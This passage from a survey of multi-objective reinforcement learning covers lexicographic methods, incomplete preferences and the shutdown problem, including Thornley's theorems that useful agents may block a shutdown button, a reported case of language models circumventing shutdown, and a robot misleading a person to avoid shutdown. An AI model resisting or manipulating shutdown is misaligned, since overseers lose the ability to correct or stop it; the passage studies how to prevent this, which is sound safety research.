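- **Randomise.** Tossing a coin between the first two places gives an expected yield of (1.5, 1.5), which dominates (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies that are best for some weights are enough to match or beat every other policy. The planner needs the full Pareto front only if f is non-linear and randomising is forbidden. But each expedition still brings back only one mineral, which doesn't help an owner who needs both every time. Doctors choosing a treatment may also consider it wrong to toss a coin.
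- **Alternate.** If the company chooses again every day, it can alternate between the first two places. With a discount factor of 0.9, that yields about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for always going to the third. However, no weights make alternating strictly better than staying at the better of the first two places. With equal weights it ties with both.
- **Reward the policy directly.** As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out, some scalar reward makes any given policy optimal if that policy takes a fixed action in each state. The owner could simply reward going to the third place. But then the owner has to know the right policy beforehand, and the reward no longer measures minerals.

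*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier experiments by Vamplew and others in which a lexicographic method with thresholds clearly outperformed weighted sums when most of the good policies lay in concave parts of the front. Weighted sums did better when rewards arrived along the way instead of only at the end, because the lexicographic method couldn't account for rewards already received.

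### Four rules for choosing a policy

A designer who doesn't add up J1, J2 and so on needs another rule. Skalse and Abate define four:

- **Lexicographic:** apply the lexicographic order to J1, J2 and so on.
- **Max-min:** prefer the policy whose lowest value is higher.
- **Thresholds met:** set a threshold for each objective, and prefer the policy that reaches more of them.
- **Constraint, then objective:** set a minimum for J1. Among policies that reach it, prefer the higher J2. A policy that reaches it beats one that doesn't, and if neither does, prefer the higher J1.

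Suppose the robot's designer measures each objective as the percentage of runs that meet it, and has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | J1 (no collision) | J2 (delivered) | J3 (battery saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99 | 50 | 60 |
| Steady | 96 | 78 | 40 |
| Even | 90 | 76 | 75 |
| Hasty | 70 | 95 | 90 |

All four are on the Pareto front. Each rule selects a different policy when the thresholds are 95, 80 and 80 and the constraint rule requires J1 to be at least 95.

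| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Cautious ≻ Steady ≻ Even ≻ Hasty |
| Max-min | Even ≻ Hasty ≻ Cautious ≻ Steady |
| Thresholds met | Hasty ≻ Cautious ∼ Steady ≻ Even |
| Constraint, then objective | Steady ≻ Cautious ≻ Even ≻ Hasty |

Under the lexicographic rule, a 3-point gain in safety outweighs a 28-point loss in delivery, and so would a safety gain of a hundredth of a point. The constraint rule leads to the opposite choice because safety above 95 doesn't count. Counting thresholds selects a policy that has a collision in 30% of runs, since missing the safety threshold by 25 points counts the same as missing it by one. It also ranks Even last because Even narrowly misses all three thresholds, although max-min ranks Even first.

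Of the four, only max-min compares the numbers for different objectives with each other, so its result depends on their units. If the designer scored the battery from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the lowest value would be 78 for Steady and 76 for Even, and Steady would win.

Once we know which policy a rule chooses, we can find weights that reproduce any of these choices. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, for example, Even scores 421 and the others at most 407. But a new policy with values of 98, 40 and 95 would score 429 and replace Even, whereas max-min would still select Even. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no scalar Markovian reward gives the same ranking of all policies as any of the four rules.

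Someone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can reply that this counts against the rules. Max-min ranks the first two mining policies equally, since each has a lowest value of 0, but it ranks a coin toss between them higher, since the toss has a lowest expected value of 1.5. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be as good as each of them. Max-min may suit an owner whose clients share the proceeds of many expeditions, but on any single expedition the coin toss leaves one client with nothing.

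### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

The lexicographic rule is the closest of the four to a priority base, and researchers have built many learning algorithms for it. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed the first in 1998. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) generalised it and proved that their versions converge.

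The basic version extends Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s. The lexicographic agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective. In each state, it proceeds as follows:

1. Occasionally, and less often as time goes on, it tries a random action.
2. Otherwise, it starts with all the actions and finds the highest estimate on the first objective.
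3. It crosses off every action whose estimate is more than a small tolerance τ below the highest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next objective, using only the actions that remain, until it has gone through all the objectives.
5. It picks at random from whatever is left.
6. After acting, it moves each estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. It looks for this best estimate only among actions that the higher-priority objectives would leave on the list.

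The restriction in step 6 prevents the values of lower objectives from being based on actions that the agent will never take. Suppose the robot is one step away from the junction. The shortcut has a delivery value of 1 and the detour 0.81, but the shortcut fails on safety. An unrestricted update would give the step towards the junction a delivery value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The restricted update gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is what the robot will achieve.

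Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a lexicographically best policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. They presumably mean the smallest gap above zero, because the literal condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never matter. A designer usually can't know this gap in advance. They also show that, for any τ, the loss on each of the first two objectives is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of one percentage point at each decision can therefore lead to a loss of up to ten points overall.

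When a problem has too many states to list in a table, Skalse and colleagues adjust the policy's parameters directly. Their algorithm improves the objectives one at a time, in the order the designer sets, while keeping each earlier one within a tolerance of the level it reached. At any moment it is increasing a weighted sum of the objectives, but it finds the weights itself, raising the weight on a higher-priority objective whenever that objective falls too far.

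Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with methods that maximise reward under a safety constraint. In a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward, while the other two earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained methods. At a simulated road intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, although the cars got better at reaching their destinations. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. But if a car can't learn to avoid collisions, a designer who put safety first might prefer that it stay parked.

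Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, criticise earlier methods for needing thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards. Their algorithm computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that objective fastest. It considers only directions in which a small step wouldn't worsen any higher-priority objective, and takes the one closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient. It often optimises only the first few objectives so that the top ones get enough training. In a simulation with an obstacle in front of a goal, two earlier lexicographic methods scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, while the new method managed both. With two goals, swapping their priorities changed which side of the obstacle the agent preferred. All these tests used one simple two-dimensional environment.

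*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on stored data, so a robot can learn without crashing. It first minimises the expected safety cost, then maximises reward while keeping that cost within a budget. The final policy only has to stay within the budget, not match the lowest cost, so the method follows the "constraint, then objective" rule, although the paper calls it lexicographic. The difference matters because Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under their axioms, a lexicographic problem always has a policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point, which a problem with constraints may not have.

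The order can also include more than safety and performance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises its expected number of norm violations, then its non-compliance with norms it has overruled, and only then maximises reward.

### Slack and the cycles it can cause

Learned values are estimates, which almost never tie exactly. A lexicographic robot that puts safety first and has no tolerance will choose a policy with an estimated collision risk of 1.00% over one with 1.01%, however much better the second is at delivery. Designers therefore add slack so that small differences count as ties.

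The most obvious way to rank policies while keeping objectives separate is to compare the policies in pairs. For example, a designer might treat a difference in collision risk of up to one percentage point as a tie, and break ties by delivery.

| Policy | Collision risk | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8% | 70% |
| Fast | 1.6% | 90% |

Medium is better than Slow, because their risks differ by only 0.8 points and Medium delivers more. Fast is better than Medium for the same reason. But Slow is better than Fast, because their risks differ by 1.6 points. The result is a cycle:

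Fast ≻ Medium ≻ Slow ≻ Fast

A robot that switched whenever it found a better policy would never stop switching. With a single objective, such a threshold makes indifference intransitive, as with the grains of sugar, but strict preference stays transitive. With a second objective, strict preference can become intransitive too, because the second objective turns each tie into a strict preference.

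The repair is to measure slack from the best attainable value instead of from the other policy in the pair. Write Π for the set of available policies and ε for the slack. The first step keeps

Π₁ = {π in Π : (highest J1 in Π) − J1(π) ≤ ε}

and the next step applies the same filter to J2 within Π₁. Skalse and colleagues define lexicographic optimality this way, and step 3 of their algorithm does the same with actions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also uses this filter, in a planner whose first objective is the worst cost at any point on the route. In the example, the lowest risk is 0%, so Slow and Medium pass and Fast doesn't. Medium delivers more than Slow, so the robot chooses Medium. No cycle can arise, because every policy faces the same benchmark.

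However, the benchmark depends on which options are available. If Slow becomes impossible, the lowest available risk rises to 0.8%, Fast passes the filter, and the robot switches from Medium to Fast. Removing Slow, which the robot would not have chosen, therefore doubles its collision risk.

A fixed limit, such as a collision risk of at most 1%, avoids this. In Tercan and Prabhu's travel-time example, "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack, and "in 30 minutes" is a fixed threshold. To set a fixed threshold, the designer must know roughly what is achievable, and Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic learning partly for cases where nobody knows how safe a policy can be.

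Fixed thresholds also make learning harder. Whether the robot needs to hurry to arrive within 30 minutes depends on how long it has been travelling, so the value of an action no longer depends only on the current state. Tercan and Prabhu find that Q-learning with thresholds performs badly in most cases for this reason. Slack has a similar limitation. Kyle Wray and colleagues proved that their slack-based planning method converges if the slack is small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu consider slack that small generally too tight to express what users want.

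## The case for allowing incomparability and absolute priority

An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can weigh any trade-off between its objectives on a single numerical scale. Some researchers doubt that a safe agent should do this. One proposal is to leave some pairs of options unranked, which violates completeness. Another is to give one objective absolute priority even under risk, which violates continuity. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for both in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

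### Several utilities instead of one

The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that his view has had many defenders. The usual way to represent an agent with incomplete preferences is to give it a set U of utility functions. In the version for lotteries, which Gorno (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, attributes to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), the rule is:

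p ⪰ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

If no utility in the set ranks p below q and at least one ranks p above q, then p is strictly better than q. If one utility ranks p higher and another ranks q higher, p and q are incomparable.

Suppose each of the delivery robot's options has a score for delivery and a score for energy. The designer thinks a point of either could be worth up to three points of the other, but can't say which matters more. The set then contains two utilities, with weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3).

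| Option | Value with weights (3, 1) | Value with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 12 | 4 |
| (4.5, 0) | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 12 |

Both utilities rank (4.5, 0) above (4, 0), but they differ on how each compares with (0, 4). The designer can therefore improve (4, 0) to (4.5, 0) and still have no ranking between it and (0, 4). If the designer were indifferent between (4, 0) and (0, 4), anything better than (4, 0) would also be better than (0, 4). Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls incomparability a "preferential gap" and says it differs from indifference in practice because it can remain after one option improves. The gap here is wide, because the delivery score has to reach 12 before both utilities rank the first option at least as high as (0, 4).

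The size of the set determines how much the agent leaves unranked. A set with one utility gives a complete ranking. A set consisting of one utility for each objective gives Pareto dominance, which is all that a vector reward provides when the designer knows nothing about the weights. Most designers know something about them, so their rankings fall between these two.

People can also lack a ranking for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who have a complete ranking and would find it by thinking harder, people who could complete their ranking in several ways, and people who couldn't complete it at all. Someone in the last group might be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. A set of utilities doesn't distinguish these cases, even though asking someone more questions only helps if they have a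 ranking to find.

Sets of utilities give an odd result under risk. Compare (2, 2) for certain with a fair coin toss between (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5). With either set of weights, (2, 2) is worth 8 and the toss has an expected value of 9, so the robot prefers the toss. Yet it knows that it won't prefer either outcome of the toss to (2, 2). This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and proposes giving up independence.

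Dropping completeness has two further consequences. *The shape of incomplete preferences* finds that if the agent has to form its own probabilities, deleting the completeness axiom isn't enough to get a convenient set of probability–utility pairs. The usual axiom that makes utilities independent of the state of the world must also be strengthened. Gorno warns that a series of acceptable options can approach an unacceptable one. For example, (2.5, 0.5 + ε) is incomparable to (4, 0) for any small positive ε, because the weights (1, 3) slightly favour the first option. At ε = 0, those weights give a tie and the other weights favour (4, 0) by 12 to 8. A planner that refines its answer step by step could therefore end up with an option that is worse than another.

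### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The best-known argument against incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the robot has (4.5, 0) and a trader offers to swap it for (0, 4). The robot doesn't rank the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers (4, 0) for (0, 4), and again the robot may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with (4, 0), which is worse than (4.5, 0) under every utility in the set.

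The loss can be much larger than half a point. The robot could swap (4.5, 0) for (0, 1.6) and then (0, 1.6) for (0.6, 0), because it doesn't rank the two options in either swap. Together, the swaps would reduce its delivery score by 87%.

This argument is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. The stamp collector strictly preferred each stamp she paid for, whereas the robot merely has no reason to refuse the swaps. The money pump works only if the robot accepts any swap it doesn't consider worse.

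One defence is to keep the current option unless the new one is strictly better. The robot then refuses (0, 4), so the trader's scheme fails. But the robot's choices depend heavily on which option it starts with. A robot that starts with (0, 4) would refuse both (4.5, 0) and (11, 0).

A less rigid defence lets the robot swap between incomparable options but forbids any option worse than one it has already given up. Under this rule the robot can accept (0, 4), but it must then refuse (4, 0), because it gave up (4.5, 0) earlier. It finishes with (0, 4), which is not worse than its starting point.

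The rule blocks the pump but makes the robot's choices depend on its history. Two robots that both hold (0, 4) and face the same offer may have to act differently because one of them used to hold (4.5, 0). The robot therefore needs a record of the options it has passed up, and the designer has to add that record to the state before using any planning method that considers only the current state. If the record is lost, for instance when the software is replaced, the trader can start the pump again.

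The rule also makes the robot act as if it had preferences that nobody gave it. After the first swap, it reliably keeps (0, 4) over (4, 0), although the designer ranked neither above the other. An observer could explain both choices with the weights (1, 3) alone. Critics of incompleteness can ask why the designer didn't pick those weights at the start, and the best answer is that the designer didn't know them. The rule lets the robot choose either way at first and only requires consistency afterwards.

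### When people can't choose

Benavoli and colleagues give a different argument for incompleteness, based on assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to infer it from her behaviour. In the version they use, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can take a new action immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

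Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot defers and she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −6, so deferring is worth 5. If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 3.4. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring to her with the same error rate is worth only 8, so the robot does better by acting.

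Benavoli and colleagues model this as a signalling game. The person knows her own utility function and sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate her utility and then acts. They prove a general version of the example:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
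| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned a single best estimate of the utility from 30 noisy comparisons never deferred to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also show that the person gains nothing by lying about her preferences, because the robot is trying to satisfy them. If communicating reduces utility, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

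Incompleteness matters because a person may look as if she is making mistakes when she isn't. Suppose she has two utilities and someone forces her to choose between options that they rank differently. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she settles on a weight w for the first utility and 1 − w for the second, but that w varies slightly each time. Let t be the average weight and τ its standard deviation, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of x over y on the two utilities. The probability that she chooses x is then approximately

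Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose her two utilities are the delivery score and the energy score, and her weight on delivery varies with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks (4.5, 0) over (4, 0) almost every time, but over (0, 4) only about 62% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will interpret her choices of (0, 4) as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her, by the result in the table.

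Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several utilities and compares its actions by dominance. They prove that deferring to someone who makes no mistakes is again never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain. They expect such a robot to defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

This is a good argument for recording incomparability when people report it, instead of making them pick an answer, but a weaker one for the claim that safety requires it. The damaging result depends on the robot being certain of its utility, and a robot that is uncertain about a single utility may still defer. Even if deferring is never dominated, it may not be optimal. With several utilities, acting immediately and deferring may be incomparable, and then the designer still has to tell the robot to defer.

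### Thornley's theorems and his proposal

Incompleteness may also help with the shutdown problem, which Thornley defines as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Benavoli and colleagues report that some language models have circumvented shutdown mechanisms in experiments to finish a task.

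In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press. His first theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out as follows:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
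- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between lotteries that it finds equally good.
- It predicts its own later choices and plans by working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose the robot wants to deliver parcels and expects to deliver ten more if it stays on and none if it is shut down. If blocking the button lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, the robot's expected deliveries rise from five to nine, so it blocks the button.

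Thornley's first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but his second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference. His third is that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to control the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

If the robot's ranking is complete, it can lack a preference between shutting down and staying on only by being indifferent, and improving either option ends that indifference. For example, if it is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to deliver four parcels, it must prefer staying on to deliver five. If shutting down is instead incomparable to delivering four parcels, it can remain incomparable to delivering five, just as (4.5, 0) remained incomparable to (0, 4).

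Thornley's proposal uses such gaps in a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run. A POST agent prefers a short run with five parcels to a short run with four, but has no preference between either short run and a long one, however many parcels the long run includes.

The argument for shutdownability is that such an agent has nothing to gain from resisting shutdown. If the agent loses one parcel by blocking the shutdown button, however long the run lasts, then blocking always makes it worse off. But if it loses nothing by blocking, POST alone doesn't stop it from doing so.

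Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave in this way in small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the run. They measured two things:

- **Neutrality** is −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l), where L is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
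- **Usefulness** is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition and still collect far fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. An agent that maximises coins always extends the run and gets two. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

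The rule that blocks money pumps creates another difficulty for POST. Suppose the agent gives up a long run with ten parcels for a short run with one. If someone later offers it a long run with nine parcels, the rule forbids the swap, because nine parcels are worse than ten at the same length. The agent now reliably chooses the short run, as if it preferred to shut down. A designer who wants the agent to be neutral about shutdown needs to check that the rule against money pumps doesn't undermine that neutrality.

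Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that shutdown is hard to achieve in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would be catastrophic. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers dropping it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to stay on unless someone asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would go badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it interfered with the shutdown button after being asked not to. Such an agent violates the sixth condition.

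Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to manipulating the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that agents need special training only if they would otherwise ignore an emphatic request. This reply is convincing for an agent that already cares enough about what people want, but designers install a shutdown button partly in case the agent does not.

### Absolute priority under risk

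An agent with absolute priorities satisfies completeness but violates continuity. Under lexicographic expected utility, each outcome has a list of utilities (u₁, u₂, …). The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of u₁, uses the expected value of u₂ only to break ties, and so on down the list. Hausner's theorem, which does not assume continuity, is the foundation for this rule. Peter Fishburn surveyed the wider family of lexicographic utilities in 1974.

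For the robot, let u₁ be 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and let u₂ measure deliveries. Then 111 ≻ 100 ≻ 011. Continuity requires some gamble between 111 and 011 to be exactly as good as 100 for certain. But a gamble with any chance of 011, however small, has a lower expected u₁ than 100, so it is worse. A gamble with no chance of 011 is just 111, which is better than 100. No gamble is exactly as good as 100, so continuity fails.

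The main objection to absolute priority is that the agent refuses any added risk to its first objective, so its other objectives hardly ever affect what it does. If a delivery robot puts avoiding collisions first, it considers deliveries only when its options carry equal collision risk. That would almost never happen, because nearly everything the robot does changes the risk slightly. If checking its sensors once more reduces the risk at all, it will check them again instead of leaving the dock.

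Some defenders reply that small differences in risk should count as ties, which is the purpose of slack in learning algorithms. Another version ignores any risk below a fixed limit, but small risks accumulate. A robot that ignores collision risks of up to 0.1% per trip can have a 63% chance of at least one collision over 1,000 trips. If the designer limits the total risk to 10% instead, the robot has to stop after about 105 trips, even though each further trip is as safe as the first.

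A better reply is to give priority to something the robot can be sure of. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot under a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They argue that a rule to obey shutdown commands is easier to apply, since the command is clear and engineers can plan for its consequences. For example, a pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot shuts down. If no human can take over, the system needs some other way to reach a safe state.

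### Giving priority to the shutdown command

Benavoli and colleagues extend the assistance game by adding a shutdown command. Each act now has two parts, whether the robot shuts down and which task it carries out. They want the robot to satisfy three requirements:

1. If the person tells it to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown.
2. If she doesn't, it never causes one.
3. Its preferences about tasks don't depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the reverse.

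Given a finite set of tasks and a complete, transitive ranking, the third requirement makes utility additive, so the value of an act is a number for being on or off plus a number for the task. If the number for being on or off is fixed, the first two requirements conflict. Suppose tasks are worth between 0 and 10. The first requirement then holds for every combination of tasks only if being off is worth over 10 more than being on, while the second requires being on to be worth over 10 more than being off.

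The solution is to let the value depend on the command, by giving the robot a bonus for obeying whether the person tells it to shut down or to stay on. If there is a single task worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. With k tasks, the bonus has to exceed 10k, and Benavoli and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for any k. An infinite bonus doesn't work, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot couldn't choose between tasks.

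They therefore replace the sum with a pair, (obeys or not, value of tasks), and compare the pairs lexicographically. No number of tasks can outweigh disobedience, and the robot still chooses the better task when two acts are equally obedient. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in obedience and learning only the value of tasks. If the robot learned both from comparisons that left out the command, it would favour being on or off according to which was more common in the data.

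The proof doesn't quite establish that shutdown requires absolute priority, because a finite bonus meets all three requirements whenever the total value of the tasks has a limit. Discounting can provide that limit. If tasks are worth at most 10 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, all future tasks together are worth at most 100, so a bonus of 101 for obeying now is enough. Absolute priority is useful when nobody can set such a limit in advance.

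The model also assumes that the robot can obey with certainty. In practice its receiver might fail, and a robot that put the probability of obeying above everything else would keep testing the receiver and never start work. The designer can avoid this by giving priority to the robot's choice not to block a shutdown, rather than to the shutdown succeeding. All plans that don't block a shutdown then tie on the first part, and the robot ranks them by its tasks.

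A harder problem is that the model fixes the command before the robot acts. Obeying "shut down" earns the same score on the first part as obeying "stay on", so a robot that can influence which command it receives will compare the two on tasks, and it can usually do more by staying on. This gives it a reason to persuade or mislead the person before she decides, which Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out. The designer could add a ban on such influence to the first part, but influence is much harder to define than blocking a button. Alternatively, the robot could lack a preference between the two commands, as a POST agent would. Benavoli and colleagues note that lexicographic orders and incomplete preferences can be combined, but they leave implementing the lexicographic system to future work.

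## Which rankings a scalar reward can reproduce

A designer who wants absolute priority, max-min or a constraint could still train the robot with a scalar reward, if some scalar reward gave the same results. A scalar reward can often make the right policy optimal, but it can put every policy in the right order only if the designer's rule amounts to a weighted sum.

### Making the right policy optimal

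If the designer can list the acceptable actions in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for any other makes every policy that takes only acceptable actions optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can make a set of policies optimal, and no others, only if the set consists of all the policies that choose only from such a list. The best action in one state doesn't depend on how the agent chose in another, so an agent can combine actions from several optimal policies and still act optimally.

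Some simple goals don't fit this pattern. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors on every trip, and the designer wants it to keep to the same side in both. If a Markovian reward makes always keeping left and always keeping right both optimal, it also makes keeping left in the first corridor and right in the second optimal. A Markovian reward also can't make a random policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock.

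A scalar reward cannot express the corridor goal even if it only has to rank the four deterministic policies. The rewards from the two corridors add up, so the returns of left–left and right–right have the same total as those of left–right and right–left. The goal ranks both matching policies above both mismatched ones, which would require the matching policies to have a higher total.

David Abel and colleagues studied this kind of limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). As Skalse and Abate describe it, they let a designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. For each format, they found a task that no Markovian reward can express. They also gave algorithms that compute a reward for tasks in these formats when one exists.

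### Putting every policy in order

Skalse and Abate call a multi-objective problem scalarisable if a single reward ranks all policies exactly as the designer's rule does. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor must stay the same. They prove that if any reward R does this, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The weights can be zero or negative, because the theorem doesn't assume that the designer's rule favours improvements. The proof has four steps:

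1. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state on average, discounting later visits. The expected return of any reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. J is therefore a linear function of the counts, and so are J1, J2 and the rest.
2. The designer's rule looks only at J1 to Jk, so it ties two policies that have the same values on all of them. Those policies must then have the same J.
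3. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to this policy can move the counts in any direction the environment allows. By step 2, a move that leaves J1 to Jk unchanged also leaves J unchanged.
4. Because all these functions are linear, the same holds for large moves. J must then be a weighted sum of J1 to Jk, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The result resembles a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility function must then be a linear combination of the members' utility functions. In Skalse and Abate's version, objectives take the place of people. Their theorem doesn't follow directly from his, because he assumed finitely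 many outcomes and considered every lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to the lexicographic, max-min, threshold-counting and constraint rules. A scalar reward can reproduce each rule only in special cases where that rule is nearly trivial.

| Rule | When a scalar reward can reproduce it |
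|---|---|
| Lexicographic | After the first objective that distinguishes any policies, each of the others ranks policies in the same order, in the reverse order or not at all |
| Max-min | One objective has the lowest value under every policy |
| Thresholds met | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Constraint, then objective | All policies meet the minimum, none do, or both objectives rank policies identically |

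The max-min row omits a case where a scalar reward works even though neither objective is always the lower one. If J2 is always twice J1, and J1 can be positive or negative, the smaller value rises whenever J1 rises, so the first reward alone reproduces the ranking.

Threshold counting is the simplest example of why a scalar reward cannot reproduce these rules. As a robot shifts probability from one action to another, its expected return changes gradually, but the number of thresholds it meets changes in whole steps.

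### Whether the full order matters

Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward therefore has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. For example, a reward of −1 for each unacceptable action has the right optimum, but it gives the same score to a robot that takes one wrong turn and a robot that hits someone once, if the two errors happen at the same step.

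A scalar reward can select the same best policy as a lexicographic preference but rank the other policies differently. Suppose a robot ranks policies by J1 and uses J2 only to break ties. Its three policies have (J1, J2) values A = (10, 0), B = (10, 5) and C = (9, 100), so the lexicographic order from best to worst is B, A, C. Compared with B, C gains 95 on J2 and loses 1 on J1, so the reward J1 + εJ2 also selects B for every positive ε below 1/95. But if ε is between 1/100 and 1/95, the reward ranks C above A.

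Now add a policy D, which follows C with a small probability q and B otherwise. Its values are (10 − q, 5 + 95q). A is lexicographically better than D, because D gives up a little of J1. But the scalar reward ranks D above A whenever

q < 5ε / (1 − 95ε)

With ε = 0.001, this happens for any q below about 0.55%.

| Policy | J1 | J2 | J1 + 0.001 × J2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 10.005 |
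| C | 9 | 100 | 9.1 |
| D, with q = 0.1% | 9.999 | 5.095 | about 10.004 |

Lowering ε narrows the range of q for which the order is wrong, but no positive ε removes it.

This error is small. The scalar reward can rank a policy with a lower J1 above one with a higher J1 only if the loss on J1 is less than ε times the gain on J2. Since J2 varies by at most 100 here, that loss is never more than 0.1. Many designers would even choose D over A, since it gives up a thousandth of a point on J1 for about five points on J2. The scalar ranking is a mistake only to someone who insists that J1 has absolute priority.

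Other rules can produce larger errors. In the earlier max-min example, the weights that selected the policy Even also favoured a new policy whose lowest score was 35 points below Even's. If training found the new policy first, the robot could not increase its reward by switching to Even.

The argument from imperfect training therefore supports requiring the reward to be roughly right about the policies that training might produce, which is weaker than requiring a perfect order. A designer seldom knows in advance which policies those are. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose, in the worst case, by using a scalar reward to approximate a multi-objective rule.

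### A scalar reward for prioritised goals

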